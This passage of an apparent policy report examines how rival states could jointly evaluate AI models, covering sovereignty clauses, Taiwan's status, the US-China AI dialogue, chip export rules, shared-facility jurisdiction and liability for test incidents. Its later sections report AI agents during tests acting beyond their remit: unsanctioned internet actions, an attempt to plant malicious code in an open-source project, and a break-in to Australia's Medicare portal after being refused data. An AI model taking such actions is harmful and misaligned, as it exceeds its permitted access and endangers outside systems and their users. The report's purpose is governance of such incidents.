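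The standstill rule corresponds to the Antarctic ban on new claims, and governments would probably resist it most. When the Commerce Department lifted its controls on Anthropic's models, it kept its freedom to act again. A government might accept a standstill with an exception for emergencies, but the promise would barely constrain it if it alone decided what counts as an emergency. The written confirmation of domestic law comes from the Philippine case. It can't prevent a court from disagreeing years later, but officials preparing it would have to find any missing licence before the evaluators arrive.

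None of these six rules gives anyone the right to enter a laboratory. The Antarctic Treaty grants access separately, in Article VII, and an AI agreement would need a similar provision. The sovereignty clause alone would let governments cooperate without legal risk, but it wouldn't require them to.

### Models already have an owner

The Antarctic precedent is weaker for AI than the similarity of the clauses suggests. In 1959 no state effectively governed the Antarctic Peninsula. Each claimant controlled little beyond its own huts, so freezing the legal positions took almost nothing away from any of them. By contrast, a company and its home government already control an unreleased AI model. If states freeze their legal positions on such a model, the home government stays in control and other states have only their legal claims.

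The Falklands are a closer parallel. Britain controlled the islands throughout, and the formula setting sovereignty aside left it free to issue licences while the joint commission assessed squid stocks. A state without frontier models could likewise come to see joint evaluation as an arrangement that makes another government's control look normal. It would then have a reason to withdraw, as Argentina did.

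A without-prejudice clause also cannot stop a rival from learning. Antarctic scientists were supposed to publish their observations, so an inspector who copied down a weather reading gained nothing over the host. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model may learn how far ahead its developer is. Grieco's formula for the worth of cooperation can show how much the clause helps if it includes a legal cost, c:

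U = V − c − k(W − V)

As before, V is the state's gain, W is its rival's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. Suppose V = 4, W = 6 and the state thinks that taking part would damage its legal position by c = 2. It then cooperates only if k is below 1. A clause that fully protects its legal position reduces c to zero and raises the limit to 2. The clause therefore changes the decision of a moderately suspicious government, with k between 1 and 2, but a government with k above 2 still refuses. For the United States and China, k is probably above 2 when the test concerns cyber weapons and below 2 when it concerns a scoring method.

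The analogy fits models with published weights better, but states hardly need a clause to test those, as the International Network's exercises showed.

Such a treaty might also work for models that do not exist yet. The Antarctic signatories agreed before anyone knew whether the continent contained minerals worth mining, so none of them had much to lose. Governments could likewise agree now on how to test any future model that passes a capability threshold, while they are still unsure whose company will build it. Each would accept foreign evaluators in its own laboratories in return for sending evaluators to its rival's. A government that is confident its own companies will build such a model first has much less reason to sign.

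## Who takes part when status or leadership is disputed

A without-prejudice clause protects the claims of the governments that sign an agreement. It does little for a government whose right to sign is disputed, such as that of Taiwan, whose status has been disputed for decades. It also does not decide who should lead an institution. The United States and China recognise each other as states, but each wants to lead on AI.

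### Four formulas for Taiwan

The government of the Republic of China moved to Taipei in 1949 after losing the Chinese civil war. It still governs Taiwan, but Beijing claims the island and only about a dozen states recognise Taipei. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to Beijing in Resolution 2758, which does not mention Taiwan. Beijing argues that the resolution settled Taiwan's status as part of China, while the United States argues that it decided only who represents China at the UN. Taiwan has still taken part in international work on trade, health and aviation, under arrangements that avoid the question of its status.

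| Forum | Taiwan's formula | What the formula avoided saying | How Taiwan could lose its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO), since 2002 | Separate customs territory | Whether Taiwan is a state | No general procedure for expelling a member |
| Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), since 1991 | Member economy | Whether its president is a head of state | No expulsion procedure, but the host can obstruct attendance |
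| World Health Assembly, 2009–2016 | Observer | Whether Taiwan has a right to attend | The director-general sends no invitation that year |
| Civil aviation assembly, 2013 | Guest of the council's president | Whether Taiwan has any standing in the organisation | Nobody invites it again |

The WTO's founding agreement admits both states and customs territories that fully control their own foreign trade. In 1990, Taiwan applied to join the WTO's forerunner as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu. The name lists the islands where Taipei runs customs and does not specify who is sovereign there. Beijing insisted that China join first, which it did in December 2001, three weeks before Taiwan. Taiwan has had full membership rights since it joined. For example, it challenged Canada's duties on steel pipe, and a WTO panel largely ruled in its favor in 2016.

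APEC calls its members "economies". Taiwan joined in 1991, together with China and Hong Kong, under the name Chinese Taipei. Taiwan translates this name into Mandarin with a word for "Chinese" that refers to culture and ancestry, while China uses one that refers to the Chinese state, so the two governments agree only on the English name. By custom, Taiwan's president sends an envoy to the leaders' meeting. When China hosted the meeting in 2001, it refused to accept Taiwan's chosen envoy, a former vice-president. Taiwan skipped the meeting but remained a member.

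The health and aviation formulas gave Taiwan much less. Each year from 2009, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) invited Taiwan's health minister to observe the assembly as Chinese Taipei, where observers could speak but not vote. A 2010 internal memo, leaked the next year, told WHO staff to call the island "Taiwan, Province of China" in the organisation's own documents. In 2013 the president of the International Civil Aviation Organization's council invited the head of Taiwan's aviation authority, as his guest, to the organization's assembly, which meets every three years.

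Both formulas ended after an election in Taiwan. President Ma Ying-jeou, who held office from 2008 to 2016, had accepted that there is one China but insisted that each side could define what that meant. His successor, Tsai Ing-wen, declined to endorse this. The aviation organisation did not invite Taiwan to its next assembly, in September 2016, and the WHO stopped inviting it in 2017. Taiwan's need for health information had not changed, and its air traffic controllers still managed some of East Asia's busiest airspace. Beijing had tolerated the invitations because of a political understanding with Ma. When that understanding ended, officials could exclude Taiwan without a vote by not sending an invitation.

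Taiwan kept its seats in the WTO and APEC after the same election. The governments and their dispute were the same in all four forums, so the most likely explanation is that Taiwan was a member of these two and attended the other two by invitation. Membership apparently did not have to rest on a treaty, since APEC has none. But Taiwan is also a major trading economy, and other WTO members would lose a good deal by excluding it. That gives them a reason to defend its seat that they may not have at a health assembly.

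Governments have found other ways to include Taiwan in arrangements that would not work without it. The commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific lets a "fishing entity" accept its rules in writing and take part in decisions. These rules therefore cover Taiwan's large fleet. Arbitrators handle any disputes with Taiwan, so no one has to decide whether it could appear before a court for states. The International Atomic Energy Agency has not treated Taipei as a member since 1971, so Taiwan has no vote on the agency's rules, but it still submits to inspections of its nuclear material. The agency describes its relations with the authorities there as non-governmental.

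### A formula for Taiwan in AI testing

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs opened an AI evaluation centre in December 2023. A joint evaluation body could admit the centre by adopting a membership formula like the WTO's, open to any public testing office that controls its own test programme. The centre would then join under its own name. It could most obviously contribute to language testing, since the International Network's second exercise tested Mandarin and Cantonese without a Taiwanese team.

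If Taiwan joined a body before China did, Beijing would probably refuse to follow. If China joined first and new members needed everyone's consent, Beijing could keep Taiwan out indefinitely. The WTO and APEC avoided both problems by settling the two applications together. The International Network could admit Taiwan now without a Chinese veto, but doing so might make it harder to bring China in later.

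Taiwan matters more for hardware than for testing. Its largest chipmaker, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, but an evaluator testing a finished model doesn't need the company's help, because the chips are already in a data centre. But if an agreement tracked chips from the factory or required new monitoring features in them, inspectors would have to enter factories in Taiwan, and only Taipei can let them in or compel TSMC to cooperate. The agreement would need a promise from Taipei as the authority that enforces the law there, so observer status would not be enough. The tuna commission's formula would work better than the health assembly's, because it would let Taipei accept the rules in writing without signing as a state.

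Taiwan's partners may not need a multilateral formula for ordinary testing. The United States has no official relations with Taiwan and deals with it through the American Institute in Taiwan, formally a private corporation. US and Taiwanese evaluators could use that channel to compare their results on a downloadable model.

### Three bodies and two would-be leaders

China and the United States disagree about whose institution other countries should join, though nobody disputes the right of either to sign agreements. By the end of 2026, there were three main multilateral candidates.

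| Body | Members | Mandate | Evaluation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Ten, including the United States but not China | The science of testing AI models | Three joint exercises and shared guidance |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding members, with its seat in Shanghai | Cooperation and governance | None among its published aims |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all UN members, with companies and researchers also taking part | Discussion of civilian AI | None |

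China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Gokce (2026) reports that governments signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos among the signatories. None of these five is in the International Network. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organisation, which gives it a firmer legal basis than the Network has in its mission statement, but its aims are much vaguer than the Network's. The organisation is meant to promote cooperation and make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", which could include joint testing but does not commit signatories to it.

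The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue in August 2025, in the same resolution that set up a scientific panel on AI. The Assembly planned annual meetings, in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027, where governments would compare policies and the chairs would write a summary. The Dialogue cannot bind governments or order a test. Taiwan's government has no seat in the Dialogue because Taiwan is not a UN member.

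Members of the International Network have tested models together, but the network excludes China. The body open to both China and the United States only holds discussions. The Shanghai organisation could add a testing programme, but the United States would be unlikely to join. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, President Trump said at the APEC summit in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. China is about as unlikely to get a seat in the International Network, given the American centre's stated aims.

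Separate institutions can still use the same testing methods. The Network publishes its guidance, so testers in Shanghai can already follow its rules on prompts and scoring without joining. But they would have no say in how those rules change, and China may well prefer an organisation where it has a say.

### One dialogue with two names

The United States and China have opened their own channel. Their officials had met on AI once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel did not continue after the American administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic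 Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Trump and Xi agreed to restart AI talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had let two years pass without official talks, and argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). In September, both countries' trade negotiators took up the subject. China's commerce ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would establish the dialogue under the existing trade consultations, and that the two sides had already held a first session (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

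The U.S. and Chinese governments announced their AI dialogue separately after Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September. The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to refer to AI as super intelligence, Trump's preferred term. The dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and the next meeting would be held by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Global Times, 2026) carried the Chinese text, which described a "China-US AI dialogue" with the same purpose and a next round in November.

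When reporters asked about the difference in terms, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American choice and that the two sides could talk further "to seek consensus" (Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026)). This fell short of the agreement the White House had announced. The disagreement is harmless, though, because the US administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, and neither government gives up a legal claim by tolerating the other's word. In Taiwan's case, however, the name is a large part of the dispute.

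Both announcements also promised a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither defined an incident or specified what each government would tell the other. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each country would first need a domestic rule requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own government. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would also need technical staff to run the channel, perhaps from their existing AI safety institutions. Triolo expected one likely trigger to be an AI agent getting into websites or other online systems in either country without permission.

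Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had a higher threshold in mind, expecting the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent entered a Chinese ministry's server during a test and copied nothing, Washington would notify Beijing under Triolo's trigger but might say nothing under Chan's. If Beijing then found the intrusion, it could mistake it for espionage. A low threshold prevents that mistake, but each notice also reveals to a rival what the agent could do. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

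A channel of this kind is not an evaluation, though honest incident reports could help evaluators design safer tests.

### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

The clearest official statement on joint work on testing came from Bessent on 10 November. He told an audience in New York that the two sides expected "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange was only expected, and it would cover methods rather than access to models, so it is one of the activities from which neither side would gain much more than the other.

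Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the APEC summit. According to the Chinese account, they pledged more cooperation on AI. Washington had not published an account when The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* appeared. Xi called for coordination against safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. In the same talks, he told the American side to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The dispute over Taiwan did not stop the talks on AI, but it was easier to set aside because only the two governments met and neither had to decide what to call a Taiwanese delegation.

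American officials described further results after the trip. On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no AI system should take major military action on its own (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This goes beyond the Biden-era understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but VOA did not find it in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government had explained how the understanding would work or who would monitor compliance.

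On the same day, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he gave no details of what they would contain or when negotiations would begin. The announcement was still a change of position, since in September he had been reluctant to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead. None of these accounts mentions the exchange of testing practices that Bessent had predicted nine days before the meeting.

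### The chip rule

Four days before the presidents met, the American export-control bureau, BIS, tightened controls on AI chips by announcing an interim rule on remote access to advanced chips (BIS, 2026). Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in data centres in third countries. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027 (The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*).

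The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that, under the rule, a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure of what a chip can do. It applies to one data centre or to several that share their workloads. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

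The limit is far too high to prevent most evaluations. A single server with eight H100s can run a compressed version of Llama-3.1 405B, the model the International Network tested in its first exercise. The rule targets the computing power companies need to build and sell frontier models.

The rule may affect joint testing mainly through its legal reasoning. The bureau used to advise that renting out computing power is not an export, but the rule treats the rental as a use of the chips that can require a licence. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority under the 2018 export-control act, and notes that the bureau had earlier asked Congress to pass a law on remote access. The rule does not cover foreigners who only send questions to an American model, so it doesn't settle whether the June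 order to Anthropic was lawful. But it shows that the administration will regulate remote use without waiting for Congress, and a future order could apply the same reasoning to evaluators.

The rule also abolishes a Biden-era export category for model weights, which the government had never enforced. Abolishing it does not let developers share weights with foreign testers, because neither legal ground that BIS cited to Anthropic depended on it.

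Partners of the United States are affected too. Shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now generally need a licence, because the US government sees a higher risk that chips will reach China through them. Of these countries, Singapore has an institute that ran models in all three of the International Network's joint exercises, and Indonesia helped found the Shanghai organisation. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report each shipment, so an institute that wanted to avoid the licence might end up renting chips from an American firm.

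### Whether the dialogue is cooperation yet

BIS described the chip rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Treasury, which Bessent runs, therefore directed the new restrictions on China while also leading the AI dialogue with China. WilmerHale takes the unusual wording as a sign of a split in the American government over whether to issue the rule.

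China's commerce ministry said that the rule violated understandings between the two leaders, and threatened countermeasures. But it did not retaliate at once, and on 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium and other minerals. One of the ministry's researchers said that China was "having some patience". The meeting between the presidents also went ahead, with AI on the agenda. The two governments therefore kept talking about AI safety during an open dispute about who may use American chips, and neither first demanded that the other give way.

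Washington and Beijing kept up a set of meetings and promises, but they have announced nothing comparable to the International Network's pilot exercise. They haven't named a shared method, a model to test or the staff who would do the work, and the incident channel has no public threshold. So far this is political dialogue without settlement, and there is no public evidence of technical cooperation.

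A more hopeful reading is that talks have to come before tests, and that two months is not long. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the modest September results might already be close to the most the relationship could support. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic short-term goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks, and by that standard the dialogue has begun well.

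The AI dialogue's place in the trade talks is a weakness, though. Putting AI under Bessent and He gave the subject senior patrons, which the Geneva talks lacked, but it also tied the dialogue to a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. The published texts don't oblige either side to keep meeting about AI if the truce collapses. Taiwan lost its place at the World Health Assembly in a similar way, when the political understanding behind its invitation ended.

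The two countries' armed forces have made more progress. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials held a two-day meeting on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that a maritime working group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to reduce the risk of unsafe encounters. But by early December the two sides had still not finished a memorandum on preventing accidents that they had promised in September, partly because American officials disagreed about it.

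Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described would be a modest step for them, since neither government would have to open a model or change its position on chips.

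## Dividing legal authority inside a shared facility

If states went beyond exchanging methods and tested models in one building, they would have to agree on who may arrest a thief there, who owns what the evaluators discover, and who pays if a test causes damage outside. Governments that share laboratories have handled such questions in two main ways. On the International Space Station, each government keeps authority over its own equipment and people. At CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, the institution has legal immunity, which limits the power of the host states' police and courts over it.

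### Each module under its own government

The United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and eleven European governments signed the space station agreement in January 1998. It entered into force in March 2001, according to the US Department of State's *Space Station* (1998).

The International Space Station partners first had to decide whether to register the station as one object or as separate modules. A state keeps jurisdiction over a space object it registers, so a single registration would have put everyone's modules under one government. Zhukov (1999), in *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station*, describes this choice as a dilemma for the negotiators. They decided that each partner would register its own modules. Article 5 of the agreement, reprinted in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), gives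 each partner "jurisdiction and control" over the modules it registers and over its own nationals anywhere on the station. The European governments count as one partner and register their module through the European Space Agency.

These two rules overlap. When a Canadian works in the Japanese laboratory, Canada has authority over the person and Japan has authority over the laboratory. The agreement therefore has separate rules for the matters most likely to cause a conflict.

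Under patent law, Article 21 treats work done in a module as having happened in the country that module belongs to. If a Canadian astronaut invents something in the Japanese laboratory, the work counts as having happened in Japan. For work in the European module, any of the European governments may treat it as having happened on its own territory.

Criminal jurisdiction depends first on the suspect's nationality, much as it does for observers in Antarctica. Suppose an American astronaut hits a Japanese colleague in the European module and breaks her arm. Under Article 22, the United States may prosecute him because he is American. Japan has an interest because the victim is Japanese, and the European governments have one because it happened in their module. If any of these governments asks, the United States must consult with it. That government can then prosecute him only if, within 90 days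 of the consultation, the United States either consents or fails to give an assurance that it will submit the case to its own prosecutors. Even after giving that assurance, an American prosecutor could review the evidence and drop the case, and the agreement would give Japan no obvious next step.

The agreement has separate rules for compensation. The partners waive claims against one another for damage from station work, so Japan could not claim compensation from the United States for an experiment ruined in an accident. The waiver does not cover wilful misconduct, such as a punch, or a person's own claim for injury. The Japanese astronaut could therefore sue whether or not her colleague meant to hurt her.

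### The station after 2022, and without China

The arrangement survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In July 2022 three cosmonauts posed on board with the flags of two Russian-backed territories in eastern Ukraine, and NASA publicly rebuked Russia for using the station for political purposes. The same month, the two agencies agreed to swap seats on each other's spacecraft, and the head of Russia's agency announced that Russia would leave the station after 2024. The first swaps went ahead that autumn, and in 2023 Russia committed to stay until 2028.

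The legal rules are only part of the explanation. The Russian side of the station supplied much of the thrust that keeps it in orbit, and the American side supplied much of its electricity, so neither country could easily operate the station alone. The agreement also has no procedure for expelling a partner, and a partner must give a year's notice before leaving.

China has never been a partner in the International Space Station and built its own station instead. President Reagan's 1984 invitation went to "friends and allies" of the United States. Russia received an invitation in 1993, after the Cold War, but China did not. The agreement is open only to the governments it names and to members of the European Space Agency, so China could join only if all the partners amended it. Even a single Chinese experiment in one of the laboratories would need every partner's consent. Since 2011, American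 law has also barred NASA from working bilaterally with China without special approval, largely because Congress feared espionage.

Dividing jurisdiction by module would have worked as well for a Chinese module as for a Russian one. American legislators opposed Chinese participation because they did not want China to learn from American technology, and rules about who may prosecute whom do not address that concern. The same concern would be an obstacle to a shared AI facility.

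### CERN's immunity and its break with Russia

CERN is an intergovernmental organisation that runs the world's largest particle accelerator on the border of France and Switzerland. Its agreements with the two host states make its premises and archives inviolable, rather than dividing the site into national rooms. French or Swiss police need the director-general's consent to enter, and a court normally cannot hear a case about CERN's official work unless CERN waives its immunity. Most staff have immunity only for what they do as part of their job, so Swiss courts can try them for unrelated crimes committed in Geneva.

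French and Swiss law still apply on the site, since the immunity mainly restricts judging and enforcement.

CERN's immunity protects it from its host states, but it does not stop CERN's members from ending cooperation with another country. Russia was an observer rather than a member, and CERN suspended its observer status on 8 March 2022, two weeks after the invasion of Ukraine (Physics Today, *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine*, 2024). Russian institutes took part under a cooperation agreement, which normally runs for five years and renews automatically unless one side gives six months' written notice. CERN (2023) announced that its council, on which the member states sit, had decided to end cooperation with Russia and Belarus when their agreements expired. Cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024.

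Russian institutes had worked on all four of the accelerator's large experiments, according to CERN's *Russian Federation*. Chemistry World (2024) reported that roughly 500 scientists would lose access. The council excluded people by employer rather than nationality. Its resolution, quoted in World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow*, did not exclude Russian scientists who worked for institutes elsewhere. The American order to Anthropic in June 2026 instead excluded foreigners regardless of employer. CERN also made an exception for the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research near Moscow, an intergovernmental organisation.

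Russia thus kept its place on the station but lost its place at CERN during the same war. It owned station modules that the other partners needed, and they had no right to expel it. At CERN it had an expiring contract, and the laboratory could run without it. With only two cases, it's hard to separate the effect of the legal terms from that of the practical dependence. So a government joining an AI facility would be wise to become a full member and to contribute something the others can't easily replace.

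### SESAME

SESAME, a research centre in Jordan, runs a synchrotron, a machine that produces very bright X-rays for studying materials. Its members are much more divided. They are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey, according to ESRF, the European synchrotron in Grenoble. The World (2018) reports that Israel and Iran have no diplomatic ties, and that Turkey does not recognise Cyprus's control over the north of the island.

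The founders copied CERN's structure and set up the centre under UNESCO, the UN's scientific and cultural agency. The members fund the annual budget through a council, and Jordan offered $12 million for construction, according to CERN Courier. Experts from Israel and Iran have served as vice-presidents of the council.

SESAME found it harder to secure money from its members than to get them to attend. Physics Today's *SESAME participants put politics aside to fund synchrotron* (2012) reports that Israel, Iran, Jordan and Turkey agreed that year to provide a combined $20 million, even though assassins had killed two members of Iran's delegation. Years later Iran, under heavy sanctions, had still not managed to pay its share. Two of the nine founding members, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, have since dropped out. The centre nevertheless opened to users in 2017, and Germany has arranged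 to become its first associate member, according to COGERIL's *Germany to become Associate Member of SESAME*.

SESAME is good evidence that governments which don't recognise each other can sit on one council and share a machine. It helps that the site is in Jordan, on land no other member claims. The work is also easy to share. Scientists there have used the X-rays to test farm soil, and an Israeli who learns about an Iranian's soil sample gains almost nothing over Iran. An AI facility could copy the council and the choice of host, but its members would have much more to hide from one another. It might also need a way for a sanctioned member to contribute without a bank transfer. The space station partners already try to minimise payments among themselves by bartering services.

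### A test facility for AI models

If states set up an AI test facility without any special agreement, the host state would have full authority over it. Its police could search the building with a warrant, and its courts could order the seizure of the servers. The space station and CERN offer two ways to limit that authority:

| | Station model | CERN model |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Each government has the first right to prosecute its own nationals | The host can prosecute private crimes, but official acts need a waiver |
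| Imported weights | Under the law of the government that registers the servers | The host cannot seize them without the institution's consent |
| Logs | Under the law of the government whose servers record them | Inviolable, as part of the institution's archives |
| Results | A separate rule on ownership decides | The institution's charter decides |

The station model is harder to apply on the ground. No state has sovereignty in orbit, so the partners could divide authority over the station without taking any from a host state. A server room in Singapore or Geneva is on a state's territory. The host would have to promise not to enforce its own law there, but it would still have the only police force nearby.

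Under the CERN model, the institution's immunity covers its own property and archives, so it might not protect model weights that a developer owns and stores on a server in the facility. If an author won a copyright case against the developer in the host state's courts and asked for the developer's property as payment, a judge might give the author the weights. The host-state agreement should therefore protect anything in the facility's custody, whoever owns it, as well as backup copies and laptops outside the building.

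Neither arrangement limits the developer's home state. The space station agreement requires partners to share the technical data the work needs, but Article 19 exempts any transfer that would break a partner's national law. If an AI agreement copied this exemption, an order like the one to Anthropic would still stop the test. Even after the weights arrived, the home government could order the developer to withdraw its staff or stop supporting the model.

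Home states could also prosecute their own citizens for work at the facility, even if those citizens had immunity from the host state's courts. An American evaluator who showed controlled technology to a Chinese colleague, for example, might commit an offence under American export law wherever the facility was. To protect evaluators, every member state would have to grant immunity for authorised official acts, but the United States would probably agree to this only for transfers it had already licensed.

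Other parts of Article 19 would be more useful. A partner can mark data as export-controlled, and the recipient may then use it only for station work and may not pass it on without permission. This duty continues after a partner leaves. Under a similar rule, a government that left an AI facility could not lawfully study the weights and logs it had copied. These restrictions normally do not apply to data about safety or about connecting the partners' equipment. An AI agreement could similarly exempt warnings that an agent had escaped its test environment.

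Rivals would probably need a mixture of the two models. Each developer's weights could stay in a locked room under its home state's law, while the institution owned the shared control room and had immunity there. However, a home state that controlled the servers could withhold embarrassing logs. The station agreement provides that owning equipment does not imply owning the data it produces. An AI agreement should go further and require that the institution receive its own copy of the logs while the test is running.

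### When a test harms someone abroad

In late July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cyber security challenge 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. The institute found no resulting real-world harm but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing it.

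The behaviour began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed it on 28 July and stopped all runs within an hour. The institute then informed GitHub, the American platform that hosted the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had interacted with. It also contacted other affected parties, but its account does not mention telling any foreign government.

The OpenAI agent that reached non-public files in Australia was also taking part in a test, and it did get into a government system, the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurer. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was researching public medical spending and broke in early on 19 June, Australian time, after a health agency's website refused it some data.

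Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, which Australian staff checked once a day. They found the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

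Of the 83 days between the breach and the email, OpenAI spent about 54 unaware of the problem and 29 investigating it or deciding how to report it. A duty to report within 48 hours of discovery would have shortened the delay by about 27 days, and faster detection could have shortened it by up to 54. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee that the company now monitors its models in real time during tests, and that this let it report another improper access to the state of New South Wales within 48 hours (Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026)).

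### Whose law applied, and who had to tell whom

Australia had a strong basis for applying its law to the Medicare breach, since the portal was its own. But OpenAI and its staff were in the United States, and the law was difficult to apply to an AI agent. Computer intrusion offences usually require a person who meant to gain access without permission, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government's review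 suggested a new offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm.

No law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was voluntary, and said they would welcome a legal duty to report (The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*). The review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a deadline (Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Albanese has since promised a reporting duty and a new regulator, in legislation planned for 2027.

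The British case differs legally because the evaluator was a government body. Under the customary law of state responsibility, a government is responsible for its own agencies but ordinarily not for private companies. If the institute's runs had damaged an American hospital, the United States could have raised a claim directly with Britain, although Britain might have argued that an agent's unrequested act was not the institute's. Australia had no comparable claim against the United States over OpenAI.

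The hospital itself might have been worse off if the defendant had been a government, because states generally have immunity in one another's courts. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a Maryland man's lawsuit accusing Ethiopia of putting spyware on his computer, because part of the conduct had taken place abroad. A victim's lawsuit against a joint body with CERN's immunity could also be dismissed.

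### What the founding agreement should say

The space station agreement shows how to separate claims between partners from claims by outsiders. The partners waive claims against each other only if both the thing that causes the damage and the thing it damages are involved in station work. Suppose Australia had been a member of a joint AI body, and the body's test had broken into the Medicare portal. Australia would have waived its claim for damage to a server it had lent to the test, but not for damage to the portal, which was not part of the test. A private company or hospital outside the test would also keep its claim.

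Victims also need someone to claim against. The British institute identified several contributing causes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable by the intended means. The institute had also switched off the developers' cyber filters and allowed internet access. The model then did things nobody had asked for. A hospital with $10 million in damage should not have to work out how much was the evaluator's fault and how much the developer's. The joint body could pay the full amount from a common fund, and its members could settle their shares afterwards. For this to work, the body would have to waive its immunity for such claims or accept binding arbitration.

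The duty to notify should begin when an agent enters an outside system without permission, even if nobody has found any damage. The US-China incident channel still has no such public threshold. A joint body could require evaluators to stop the run at once and send a first warning within 24 hours. It would also need contacts who are available at night, since Australia lost a day and a half because a message sat in an inbox. Evaluators may hesitate to report their own mistakes, so the agreement could reduce penalties for those who report promptly, as Australia is expected to do for companies.

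An agent could also get into a system in a territory whose status the members dispute. If it entered a hospital's server in Taipei, a rule to notify "the government of the affected state" might start an argument about which government that was. The agreement should instead require a warning to the system's operator and to the emergency response team that serves its network. Under a without-prejudice clause, neither warning would count as recognising anyone's claim to the territory.

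## Inspecting what a state keeps secret

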